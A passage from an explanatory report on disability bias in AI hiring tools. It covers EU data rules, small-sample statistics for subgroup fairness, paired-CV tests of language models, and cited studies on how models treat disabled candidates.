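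EDF also doubts the safeguards. The organisation that wants the data decides whether it needs any, how much it needs and whether it has stayed within the limits. A rule against reuse offers little protection if nobody checks whether companies follow it, and the same reform made outside scrutiny harder. Equality bodies used to have a direct right under the AI Act to request documents about high-risk systems. They must now go through market surveillance authorities, which mostly specialise in product safety, though equality bodies keep any powers that other laws give them.

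Recordings of unusual speech are valuable to companies that build speech recognition, and sign language data includes a person's face and movements. EDF fears "unpaid data extraction", in which disabled people supply the data and bear the risks while companies own the products. Article 4a does not require companies to pay the people in the data or to give them any say in how it is used.

Duell-Piening's Verfassungsblog essay challenges the assumption that the data can be kept safe. Researchers have shown that personal data can sometimes be extracted from trained models, and rare information may be especially exposed. Removing names may not protect someone with an unusual impairment, because a few linked facts, such as disability, migration background and sexual orientation, can be enough to identify them. This is a serious objection to sharing detailed datasets, and it applies to testing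 as well as training. It has less force against a test in which a small team calculates two pass rates and deletes the records, since no model is trained on the disability data and no dataset is shared.

The essay also defends disabled people's right to withhold information. They may have good reasons to do so, and the UN disability convention protects their freedom to make their own choices. Duell-Piening worries about unavoidable services that demand more personal information than they need. A job application can easily become one if its disability question has no option to decline. The convention also obliges governments to consult disabled people on matters that affect them, which for Duell-Piening include the rules on how organisations categorise and use disability data.

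More representative data would address only some of what people mean by bias. Duell-Piening distinguishes between inaccurate or discriminatory results, demeaning stereotypes in a system's output, and people's tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. Better data on speech impairments might reduce the wrongful rejections in the example, but it would not stop a recruiter from accepting a low score without watching the recording. The essay mentions adapting a system to the individual, or personalisation, as an alternative to sorting people into categories.

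The reply to these objections is that an untested system also harms people, and does so without their consent. In the example, 13 suitable applicants with a speech impairment fail, and without disability data nobody would notice the pattern. Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the EU's data protection authorities acknowledged that undetected bias carries its own risks. An employer that holds no disability data can also truthfully tell a court that it has no evidence of a problem.

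That reply is a convincing argument for testing, but it does not justify an employer taking data from existing medical or adjustment records when a paid panel would reveal the same fault. A panel also meets EDF's demands for consent and payment, and can give disabled people a part in designing the test. It cannot help where an impairment is so rare that even a well-funded panel finds only two or three people who have it. An accessible alternative to the automated interview will help those people more than another dataset would.

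## Comparing results across disability groups when numbers are small

Subgroup evaluation means measuring a system's results or errors separately for each group. It has four steps: choosing the groups, choosing what to measure, calculating it along with a range that allows for chance, and deciding what conclusion the numbers can support. The last step is usually easy when each group has thousands of people, but it takes most of the effort when each has 24.

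### Choosing the groups and the measure

The employer should choose which groups to compare based on how the system could go wrong. For the video interview, it can ask whose results each input would distort. Counting pauses might lower the scores of people who stammer and people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. Poor transcription affects some deaf people and some people with cerebral palsy. A countdown clock may trouble an applicant who speaks fluently but has an anxiety disorder.

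These groups cut across diagnoses, and one applicant may belong to several. The simplest approach is to compare each group with everyone outside it, as *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) does for medical systems. The employer should write down its groups before seeing any results, because an analyst who tries enough groupings will eventually find one that shows a gap or one that hides it.

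The choice of measure depends on how much data there is. A true positive rate covers only the suitable people in a group, so it rests on a smaller number than the group's size suggests. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness corrections for a vendor's early warning system, reports results for 42 people of unknown gender. Their true positive rate is 67%, with a 95% interval from 44% to 88%. The published rates imply that this figure is based on only 18 of the 42. One of the corrections raised the rate to 72%, which means one more person was correctly identified.

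An employer without a panel of expert judges can use only the selection rate. It should count everyone who started the interview, including people who gave up halfway and people whose recordings the software could not process. If it counts only completed interviews, the comparison leaves out the applicants for whom the system failed most badly.

### Ten thousand applicants and the four-fifths rule

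Suppose the employer now uses the model in a larger recruitment round, with a higher pass mark and no panel. The employer knows about a disability only if the applicant disclosed it on a voluntary form.

| | Applicants | Passed | Selection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosed a disability | 600 | 156 | 26.0% |
| Everyone else | 9,400 | 2,694 | 28.7% |

Dividing 26.0 by 28.7 gives a ratio of 0.91. An American analyst would probably compare that with the four-fifths rule, which comes from the 1978 federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the rule, a group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection procedure disadvantages the group, if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. A ratio of 0.91 is well above that threshold.

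The rule is a crude screen. It doesn't adjust for group size. In a group of ten, two passes give a ratio of 0.70 and three give 1.05, so one person's result can decide whether the group satisfies the rule. The rule also compares only pass rates. If one group passes 99% of the time and another 90%, the ratio is again 0.91, but the second group fails ten times as often. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on fairness testing in small groups, criticises the rule for lacking a statistical basis and notes that it can miss disparities and create false ones.

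The guidelines concern race, sex and ethnic group, never applied to disability, and may not last much longer. In a 9 June opinion, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. OPM, the federal government's personnel agency, then removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported in October that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

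National Law Review points out that rescinding the guidelines would leave statutory liability for disparate impact in place. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) also has its own statutory rule on selection criteria. For disability, a ratio above 0.8 has therefore never legally protected an employer, and ending the guidelines would change little.

### What undisclosed disabilities do to the comparison

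Now suppose that 900 of the other 9,400 applicants are disabled but did not say so, and that 144 of them passed. The true figures are:

disabled applicants: (156 + 144) ÷ (600 + 900) = 300 ÷ 1,500 = 20%

non-disabled applicants: (2,694 − 144) ÷ (9,400 − 900) = 2,550 ÷ 8,500 = 30%

The ratio is 0.67, well below four-fifths.

Non-disclosure distorts the first comparison in two ways. The smaller distortion comes from counting 900 disabled people in the comparison group, which lowers that group's pass rate from 30% to 28.7%. If the 600 disabled applicants who disclosed and the 900 who didn't had both passed at 20%, the rate for disabled applicants overall, the employer would have calculated a ratio of 0.69, close to the true one. The much larger distortion arises because the applicants who disclosed were not typical of disabled applicants. They passed at 26%, while those who didn't disclose passed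 at 16%. Perhaps the applicants who disclosed also asked for extra recording time and got it.

A statistical interval does not reveal this error. The 95% interval around the disclosed group's 26% runs from about 23% to 30%, which excludes the true rate of 20%. Adding more applicants with the same pattern of disclosure would only narrow the interval around the wrong rate.

*Co-designing for Compliance* (2026), a paper on monitoring hiring algorithms, sets out the standard statistical distinction between three kinds of missing data. People may leave a question about a sensitive characteristic blank at random, which the paper calls nearly impossible. Whether they answer may depend on something the employer can observe, such as education, and the analyst can then correct for it. Or it may depend on the sensitive characteristic itself, and then nobody can work out the size of the bias from the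 answers received. Missing disability data is usually of this third kind, since fear of discrimination is a common reason for not disclosing a disability.

The employer can still calculate how bad the hidden problem would have to be. It needs an outside estimate of how many applicants are disabled. If applicants resembled the UK's working-age population, the 18% figure that Binns and Kirkham cite would imply 1,800 disabled people among 10,000. Allowing for the possibility that disabled people apply less often, the employer might assume 1,500, of whom 900 are undisclosed, and then vary the number of those 900 who passed:

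| Undisclosed disabled applicants who passed | Their selection rate | Ratio for all disabled applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 234 of 900 | 26% | 0.90 |
| 197 of 900 | 22% | 0.80 |
| 144 of 900 | 16% | 0.67 |
| 90 of 900 | 10% | 0.54 |

The ratio falls below four-fifths if 196 or fewer of them passed. This is plausible, so the employer should report 0.91 only with the table beside it. An anonymous survey or a separate row for applicants who ticked "prefer not to say" could narrow the range. Employers often count these applicants as non-disabled. An unusually low pass rate among them would be a reason to look further.

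American employers may soon have self-reported disability data on fewer people. According to DLA Piper's *US federal*, federal contractors had to stop using the government's disability self-identification form by 21 September 2026.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, used US census survey data to simulate audits that compare several models and recommend one. Hiding some or all of the race and sex labels changed the recommendation in 37% of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed, which also changed the sampled data, changed it in 54%, so missing labels mattered less than ordinary variation between reruns. But Tomar hid the labels only when training and correcting the models, and used the full set to measure the results. The finding is therefore less reassuring than it seems for an employer with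 900 undisclosed disabled applicants, which also lacks some of the labels it needs to measure results.

### What 24 people can show

Of the 600 applicants who disclosed a disability, 24 reported a speech impairment, and 2 of those 24 passed. Their pass rate was 8.3%, compared with 28.5% for all other applicants (2,848 of 9,976). The gap is large, but with only 24 people, a large gap could arise by chance.

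A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying pass rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If analysts calculated such intervals for many samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For a proportion from a small group, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With k passes among n people, p = k/n and z = 1.96, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

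For 2 passes out of 24, the interval runs from about 2% to 26%. It excludes 28.5%, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the gap. (The comparison rate is also an estimate, but with nearly 10,000 people it is accurate to within a percentage point.)

The formula taught in introductory courses, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives a range from −3% to 19% here, but a pass rate can't be negative. The bootstrap, another common method, draws thousands of new samples from the existing one and measures how much the result varies. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small samples. If none of the 24 had passed, every new sample would also contain no passes, so the bootstrap interval would run from 0% to 0%, while Wilson's formula would give 0% to 14%.

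If one more of the 24 had passed, the selection rate would be 12.5% and the interval about 4% to 31%, which includes 28.5%. A reviewer who relied on the interval alone would report a disparity with two passes and no disparity with three, a difference of a single recording. Neither report would be sound. Two passes are a serious warning that requires follow-up, and three would be nearly as serious.

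The employer should also ask how likely its test was to find a problem. If the model halved the chance of passing for people with speech impairments, an interval based on 24 applicants would exclude 28.5% only about 31% of the time. The employer would need about 70 applicants to raise that to 80%. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* found the same pattern in an experiment with an artificial gap of 15 percentage points. The method detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 members and about 95% when it had 120.

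The paper also proposes a measure called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of the interval around the gap, or zero if the interval includes zero. In the hiring example, a rough calculation gives 2.7 percentage points with two passes (28.5 minus 25.8) and zero with three. The measure stops developers from acting on random variation, but a reader could easily take a zero to mean the system is fair. The paper therefore recommends publishing the raw gap, the interval, the group's size and the smallest gap the test could have detected, and calling an unconfirmed gap "unresolved".

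*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) similarly argues that comparing artificial survey respondents with thirty real people cannot support a strong claim in either direction.

### Testing many groups, and groups that overlap

Most employers will test more than one disability group. If the model treats everyone alike and the employer runs ten independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. To reduce this risk, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten tests, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.5%.

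The speech result meets the 5% threshold but not the corrected one. The paper's standard test divides the difference between two rates by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. For the speech result this gives 2.2, which corresponds to a p-value of about 3%. If both groups had the same underlying pass rate, a gap at least this large would arise about 3% of the time.

So the correction reduces false alarms but makes the tests miss more real problems, especially in small groups. A sensible compromise is to name the main concern in advance, test it at the ordinary threshold, and apply the correction to the exploratory tests that follow. For example, an employer that scores speech has an obvious reason to test first for unfairness to people with speech impairments.

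Disability also overlaps with other characteristics. A speech recogniser might work for a native speaker who stammers and for a fluent speaker with a foreign accent, but fail for someone with both a stammer and a foreign accent. The average results for people who stammer and for people with foreign accents could still both look acceptable. But splitting the data by combinations of characteristics soon leaves very few people in each group. Six types of impairment, two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 180 combinations, so the 600 applicants who disclosed a disability would average about three per combination.

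Software often deals with small groups by setting a minimum group size. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox, lets users set that minimum and limit how many characteristics they combine. Tomar leaves out groups with fewer than 25 people. A minimum keeps unstable numbers out of a report, but a minimum of 25 would remove all 24 applicants with speech impairments from the employer's results. It is better to list such groups with their counts and mark them as unresolved, provided the list does not identify anyone.

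Another option is to publish the result for the worst-off group, so that a good average can't hide it. But the lowest of many noisy figures will look bad even if the model treats every group alike. With ten separate groups of 24 and the same underlying pass rate of 28.5%, the chance that at least one group records two passes or fewer is about 16%. Which group comes last is also partly luck. Tomar found that the worst-off group changed in 73% of cases where a particular fairness correction seemed to help one group but left an overlapping one worse off. It changed 58% of the time between two uncorrected models that differed only in their random seed and sampled data. A report should include how often the worst-off group changes when the analyst repeats the test.

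*Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that comparing many groups two at a time can also obscure important information, and calls for additional checks, such as whether a system reinforces existing hierarchies among the groups. An employer could check whether the lowest-ranked groups are the ones recruiters have traditionally turned away. Ten small gaps that all follow that pattern deserve attention even if none is statistically significant on its own.

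### Getting more information about a small group

There are several ways to learn more about the 24 applicants, and each has a cost. Two of them simply add people:

| Group | Passed | Selection rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech impairment, this round | 2 of 24 | 8.3% | 2% to 26% |
| With 36 deaf applicants whose speech the software transcribes badly | 8 of 60 | 13.3% | 7% to 24% |
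| Speech impairment, three rounds | 7 of 72 | 9.7% | 5% to 19% |

Pooling related impairments makes sense when the same feature probably affects all of them. Here that feature is poor transcription. Wheelchair users have no obvious disadvantage under the model, so adding them would bring the pooled rate closer to average and hide the problem. Even a well-chosen pool can mislead, because one impairment in it may cause most of the gap.

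Pooling results over several rounds avoids mixing impairments. It needs only totals from each round, so the employer can still delete individual answers afterwards. But the vendor may have changed the model between rounds, in which case the pooled figures would combine results from two different systems. The pass mark or the competition may also have changed, so the analyst should compare applicants with others in the same round before combining the results.

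Partial pooling, which uses a hierarchical model, is a compromise between treating each group alone and merging them all. The model estimates a rate for every group and pulls each estimate towards the average for similar groups. Small groups move most. A simple version is

estimate = (k + m × average rate) ÷ (n + m)

where m works like a number of imaginary applicants who pass at the average rate. Take an average of 26% and m = 40. The estimate for 2 passes out of 24 is 19%, whereas a group with 20 passes out of 240, the same raw rate, gets 11%. A full hierarchical model works out from the data how strongly to pull: a lot if the groups have similar results, and little if they differ widely.

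*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) tested four models for sparse groups, including a hierarchical one, on data from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) reports reliable estimates even for some groups with fewer than 25 observations. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) borrowed information across racial groups to assess a COVID-19 risk model. Its estimates for Black patients were useful even though only 11 of them were in the key error category, but the intervals for American Indian and Alaska Native patients were still too wide.

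A more basic problem with partial pooling is that it assumes disability groups resemble one another until the data show otherwise, whereas a model that scores speech is likely to treat people with speech impairments differently. The reassuring 19% estimate comes largely from applicants with other disabilities. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* accepts that a model can learn about one group from another, but only carefully and in very specific circumstances. For the video interview, the employer should borrow data only from people whose speech causes similar problems for the software, and publish the raw result of 2 out of 24 next to the adjusted estimate.

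A paid test panel can measure errors much more precisely, because it can include far more people with speech impairments than would ever apply. The vendor then has to record a comparison group under the same conditions.

Finally, reviewers can examine individual cases. Only 22 applicants with speech impairments failed, so a recruiter could watch all their recordings in a few days, alongside the transcripts and the measurements that lowered each score. If the software transcribed half of what an applicant said, the score is clearly unreliable, even without a significance test. Case review produces no error rate, and reviewers may share the prejudices of the recruiters whose decisions trained the model. They should therefore use written criteria and also watch recordings of a sample of other applicants. For groups too small for statistics, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends evidence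 of this kind, covering how the procedure works, which features it uses and how the characteristic could affect the result.

### Statistics as legal evidence

The law does not require a 95% interval. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), a case about a promotion test that minority ethnic and older candidates passed less often, the UK Supreme Court described statistics as a common way to prove indirect discrimination, but claimants do not have to use them. A practice also need not harm every member of the group, as Binns and Kirkham explain, so the two applicants who passed would not defeat a claim by one who failed. *Essop* relied on pass rates, but the same court had addressed cases without figures more directly in *Homer v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire Police* (2012), saying that the current definition of indirect discrimination was meant to remove the need for statistical comparisons where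 no statistics exist.

An applicant who stammers could rely on a faulty transcript, a speech and language therapist's evidence or tests with altered recordings instead of group statistics. British civil courts decide facts on the balance of probabilities, so an uncertainty interval that narrowly includes the comparison rate does not settle a case in the employer's favour. A claim for a reasonable adjustment concerns one person's disadvantage and needs no group statistics. The preamble to the EU's employment directive leaves the rules of evidence to national law, which may allow claimants to prove indirect discrimination by any means, including statistics.

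Good fairness figures do not prove that a system is lawful either. In its guidance *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns organisations not to rely on algorithmic fairness techniques to comply with discrimination law, because they do not necessarily match that law and may contradict it.

American courts have given statistics a larger role in race and sex cases than in disability cases. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations would be suspicious. The gap for applicants with speech impairments is 2.2 standard deviations, at the low end of that range. Under the ADA, their claim need not depend on this calculation, because the ban on criteria that screen out disabled people also protects a single applicant. A ratio of 0.91 across all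 disabled applicants would not defeat that person's claim.

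## Testing language models by changing only the disability information

The employer has only 24 applicants with speech impairments, but if its software reads written applications, the employer can invent as many as it needs for testing. In a paired-input test, the tester gives a system two inputs that differ only in the disability information and compares the outputs. Economists have long tested human employers this way, by sending them pairs of fictitious applications. Researchers now use the method to look for disability bias in language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some employers use these chatbots to sort CVs.

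### Running a paired-input test

Suppose the employer adds a language model that reads each CV and answers yes or no to whether the applicant should go on to the video interview. The employer or the vendor can test it as follows:

1. Write 50 invented CVs for each of 40 vacancies, 2,000 in all. They should range from weak to strong, because a model that accepts everybody cannot show a gap.
2. Make two versions of each CV. One includes the sentence "I have a stammer" and the other "I have a twin", so that both are the same length.
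3. Give the model each version separately, with the instructions and settings that the employer uses in practice.
4. Count the pairs in which the two versions get different answers.
5. Repeat the test with other wordings and other impairments.

Suppose the results are:

| | "Twin" version passes | "Twin" version fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Stammer" version passes | 840 | 56 |
| "Stammer" version fails | 104 | 1,000 |

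The pass rate is 47.2% for the "twin" versions and 44.8% for the "stammer" versions, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. Only the 160 pairs with different answers contribute to it. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a study of race and gender, use McNemar's test for such data. If b and c are the two kinds of disagreement, here 104 and 56, the test statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 47² ÷ 160 = 13.8

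If the stammer made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about twice in 10,000 tests. With n pairs, the 95% interval for the gap is approximately

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

or 1.2 to 3.6 percentage points. Both calculations treat the 2,000 pairs as independent, although 50 of them share each vacancy. Gao and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole job postings, together with all their pairs, when they calculate intervals.

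The tester also needs to know how often the model's answer changes when only the wording does. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model's answer changed in 14.9% of them. Rewording a sentence changed the answer in 14.1%. The employer can run the same check by replacing "I have a twin" with "I am a twin". Suppose that changes 152 answers, 77 in one direction and 75 in the other. The stammer changed a similar number, 160, but it lowered the pass rate, while the rewording barely affects it. The employer should therefore report the gap in pass rates and its direction. The tester can also compare the model's probabilities, if the model provides them, to detect shifts that don't change the answer, such as a fall from 95% to 85% in the probability of "yes".

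Some systems compare applicants side by side. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found that position significantly influenced models' choices between two or four CVs. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) ran every comparison 20 times, ten in each order, to cancel out this effect.

Forcing a model to choose can also create a gap. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested nine models on Australian CVs with hints of ethnic background. When the models had to pick a winner, one comparison produced a selection-rate ratio of 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When the models could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94% of the time, and the gap disappeared. A forced choice is still the right test if the employer's system ranks hundreds of similar applicants for a few places, because small preferences then decide who gets through. A forced choice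 would exaggerate the problem for a system that answers yes or no about each person.

Because the applicants are invented, nobody has to disclose anything and the test uses no disability data. The vendor can run it alone, without the employer's monitoring forms, and the results help show whether the vendor needs real data under Article 4a of the AI Act. A tester who starts from real CVs should remove everything that identifies their owners, since adding a stammer to a named person's CV creates a false health record. Sample size is rarely an obstacle. With the same rate of disagreement, about 6,300 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point gap.

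The test also suits claims of direct discrimination unusually well, because the two CVs describe exactly the people whom British law compares.

### Whether models choose disabled candidates less often

The largest of these experiments on disability covers 29 models and 177 US occupations. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, generated CVs from labour-market statistics and added a block stating each candidate's gender, race and whether they reported a disability. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates. The candidates also differed in their qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects:

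log(odds of choosing A over B) = β × (difference in disability status) + the effects of qualifications, gender, race and order

Across the 20 models that companies had trained to follow instructions, β was −0.066, so the odds of choosing a disabled candidate were e^−0.066, or 0.94, times those for an otherwise identical candidate without a disability. Between the two, the models would choose the disabled candidate about 48.3% of the time. Having roughly six months less education would lower a candidate's odds by the same amount.

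Results varied widely around that average, and some models favoured disabled candidates. The penalty was greater in occupations that employ more disabled people. It was also greater for candidates with no work experience, whose CVs gave the models less evidence of their skills. Their odds were about 11% lower, compared with 7% lower for candidates with experience.

Human employers appear to penalize disabled applicants more than the models do. Wang and colleagues cite a review of field experiments in which disabled applicants received 41% fewer positive responses. The comparison is rough because those employers believed the fictitious applications were real, whereas the models were choosing between two candidates on request. A small penalty in a model can also do more harm than the same penalty in one recruiter if many employers use that model. In Bone and colleagues' study of race, gender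 and age, the finished versions of ten models all shut out the same 17.3% of candidates, compared with 5.6% before the models' final training.

Wang and colleagues trace the disability penalty partly to that final stage, often called alignment, in which companies train a model on examples of good answers. In ten before-and-after comparisons, the penalty grew by 152%. But the earlier versions barely responded to anything on a CV, and alignment increased the weight on qualifications by even more, 235% to 352%. More tellingly, while the disability penalty grew, the models' preference for female and Black candidates increased about fivefold. In the one model family with fully open training data, the safety examples contained 34% less material advocating equality for disabled people than for women or men as a group, and 40% less than for racial groups. This fits the pattern but does not prove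 that the data caused it.

A yes-or-no disability status is as crude in these tests as on a monitoring form. An experiment with GPT-4, now several generations old, suggests how much the type of impairment can matter. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, took the CV of a computer science student and added a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and a membership, all related to disability. The longer CV was stronger, yet GPT-4 ranked it first in only 15 of 60 trials. The researchers then built a version of GPT-4 instructed to show an understanding of disability justice and advocate inclusive hiring.

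| Disability named in the CV | Ranked first by GPT-4 | Ranked first with the added instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disability in general | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

GPT-4 sometimes explained its choice by calling the student's research narrow, although the disability award did not change the subject of the research. All 60 trials used one CV and one job, so the figures for each impairment are only suggestive. Even when the researchers submitted two identical CVs, GPT-4 ranked one above the other in 3 of 10 trials.

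Declining to answer a disability question may not protect an applicant. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim gave five small models sets of three candidates who were identical except that one disclosed a disability, one said they had none and one declined to answer. The test covered 16 occupations and three wordings of the instructions, with candidates in random order and about 102,000 samples. Every model chose the candidate without a disability most often. Llama 3.2 and Mistral preferred people who declined to answer over people who disclosed a disability, but GPT-4o-mini did the reverse. In one explanation, Mistral praised a candidate for building a career without needing accommodations. The models had to choose one of three equally qualified people, so they had almost nothing to base the choice on except the disability answer. The results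 are good evidence of the models' preferences in that situation, but they cannot predict the gap in a system that judges each CV separately.

The gap therefore persists on average in models up to the generation of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, the newest that Wang and colleagues tested, but it is small and varies by model. Those models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently. For race, Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured applicants with typically White names by 2.1 percentage points, whereas 13 later models showed either no significant gap or one in the opposite direction. An employer should repeat the disability test whenever the vendor changes the model.

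### Favourable text that stereotypes

A model can recommend a disabled candidate and still describe that person in a demeaning way. This matters when a recruiter reads the model's summary as well as its score. *ABLEIST* (Phutane, Jung and colleagues, 2025) asked six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, to write conversations between two managers discussing a candidate. The 47 candidate profiles combined disability with gender, nationality and caste, the hereditary social rank that still affects hiring in India. Each model wrote five conversations for each profile in each of two occupations, for a total of 2,820.

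The researchers looked for eight kinds of harm, including tokenism (valuing someone mainly for the sake of diversity) and superhumanisation (crediting someone with extraordinary abilities because of their identity). At least one harm appeared in 99.7% of conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% for a candidate with no stated identity. Autistic candidates attracted more superhumanisation than other disabled candidates, including a suggestion that they might write "bug-free code". Conversations about blind candidates dwelt on whether technology could make up for their blindness. Tokenism was more common for disabled Dalits, a caste group that has long suffered discrimination, than for disabled Brahmins, who have traditionally held high status.

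The 99.7% figure needs careful reading because the prompts emphasized the candidate's identity, which made the managers likely to discuss it, and a conversation counted if it contained any one of eight harms. One of these harms is offering help the candidate has not asked for, such as suggesting assistive technology. A tactful recruiter may have to raise that subject, because an employer that knows of a disability can have a duty to make adjustments. The differences between groups and the content of individual conversations are more useful than the total.

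Judging such text is difficult even for people with relevant experience. For *DisaBench*, a Microsoft project, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) asked four people with experience of disability to assess 525 answers from three models on subjects including work, health and education. Two people assessed each answer, and they disagreed 27% of the time. Their agreement on whether an answer showed pity was barely better than chance, at 0.09 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. When both considered an answer harmful, the problem was usually stereotyping rather than open abuse.

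Automatic filters for abusive language miss most of this. Standard moderation tools flagged nothing when Phutane and colleagues ran them on their conversations. An employer should have disabled reviewers read a sample of summaries in pairs and mark phrases that appear only in the "stammer" versions. It should report that result separately from the gap in pass rates, because a model that praises a candidate's courage in overcoming a stammer may still pass people who stammer at the same rate as everyone else, and a model that writes politely and neutrally may reject them more often.

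### Disadvantages that the disability sentence does not show

Applicants rarely state a disability in a CV, so Glazko and colleagues indicated it through awards and memberships, but many disabled people have no such entries. Most of the disadvantage comes through other parts of an application, such as two years out of work, a course that took longer than usual, a slow response in a timed test, or speech that the software transcribes badly. Adding "I have a stammer" to a perfect transcript doesn't reproduce the transcription errors, so a model could treat both versions alike and still reject a real applicant whose transcript is full of them.

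The tester can vary these signals directly, for example by inserting an 18-month gap into a work history, or by repeating words in an interview transcript and adding the mistakes that speech recognition makes when someone stammers. The effects of these changes are harder to interpret than those of a disability statement, because a gap in employment has many causes and may reduce a person's relevant experience. The results are evidence of how indirect discrimination could arise, but the employer still has to ask whether penalising the change is justified.

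Asking a model for its opinion can't replace tests that change only the disability information, because agreeing with a principle in a survey is a different task from choosing between two CVs. In *BiasLab* (2026), all ten models tended to agree that candidates with employment gaps perform as well as others, but at least two of them, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, leaned slightly against that view when the statement was worded positively.

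Results also depend on the job. *Can AI Judge You?* found no overall difference in scores between names, but did find differences for some combinations of model and job. It recommends testing the model and the decision rule together for each job. A vendor's certificate showing no disability gap for software engineers is therefore weak evidence about how the same model screens call centre applicants.

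### Asking the model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to ignore disability or avoid discrimination. In Glazko and colleagues' experiment, the new instructions raised the number of trials in which the stronger CV came first from 15 to 37 out of 60. But the benefit varied by disability. The deaf candidate came first nine times instead of once, while the candidate with depression still came first only twice.

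Instructions that work in a simple test can also fail in practice. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four anti-discrimination prompts, from a brief legal reminder to a detailed set of principles. The models showed little bias until the researchers added a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Differences in interview rates then reached 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The study covered only race and gender, but employers testing for disability bias should likewise test the complete prompt that their recruiters will use.

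Asking a model to explain its decisions does not reliably reduce bias either. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, studied ethnic and social cues in anonymised CVs from Singapore and found that asking for a brief explanation slightly increased bias on average. Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased decisions, so a recruiter cannot detect the bias by reading those reasons.

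Karvonen and Marks had more success by editing the model's internal calculations. They found the numerical pattern that distinguished, for example, male from female candidates, and set every candidate's value to the midpoint between the two groups. This usually reduced the gaps to under 1%. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a model through an online service cannot use it. Disability would also be harder to neutralize than gender, because the pattern that represents blindness may have little in common with the one that represents depression.

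### Withholding the disability field

The model should never receive answers from a monitoring form. Removing them eliminates the particular bias that Kamruzzaman and Kim measured and does not disadvantage the applicant, so an employer has no good reason to include them.

The rest of the CV may still reveal the disability. Chen and Xiao excluded names and languages from the comparison, leaving only descriptions of activities and interests. The models they tested still identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time, although with faint cues the rate ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model. But when they asked models to score the CVs, the common effect of ethnic background was less than 0.13 points out of 100. A model's ability to guess a characteristic is therefore a reason to test its decisions, but not in itself evidence that they are biased. Deleting every clue also has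 a drawback, because a student who removes a disability scholarship from a CV loses the credit for winning it.

Removing disability information can harm the person it is meant to protect. Suppose an applicant's CV explains that a two-year gap in employment was for cancer treatment. If software deletes the explanation but leaves the dates, the CV shows an unexplained gap. The employer can test for this harm by scoring four versions of each CV: with and without the gap, and with and without the mention of cancer. Suppose the average score is 70 with neither, 68 with only the mention of cancer, 58 with only the gap, and 63 with both. Mentioning cancer lowers the score by two points when there is no gap but raises it by five when there is one, so deleting every mention would help applicants without a gap and hurt those with one.

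## Reweighting training data and constraining the model

If tests show that a model disadvantages disabled people, the vendor can retrain it to try to weaken the link between disability and rejection. Several techniques use disability data only during development, so the finished model doesn't need to know whether the people it scores are disabled. These techniques suit models that the vendor trains itself, such as the one that scores the video interviews. An employer that rents a language model through an online service usually can't retrain it this way.

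### How reweighting works

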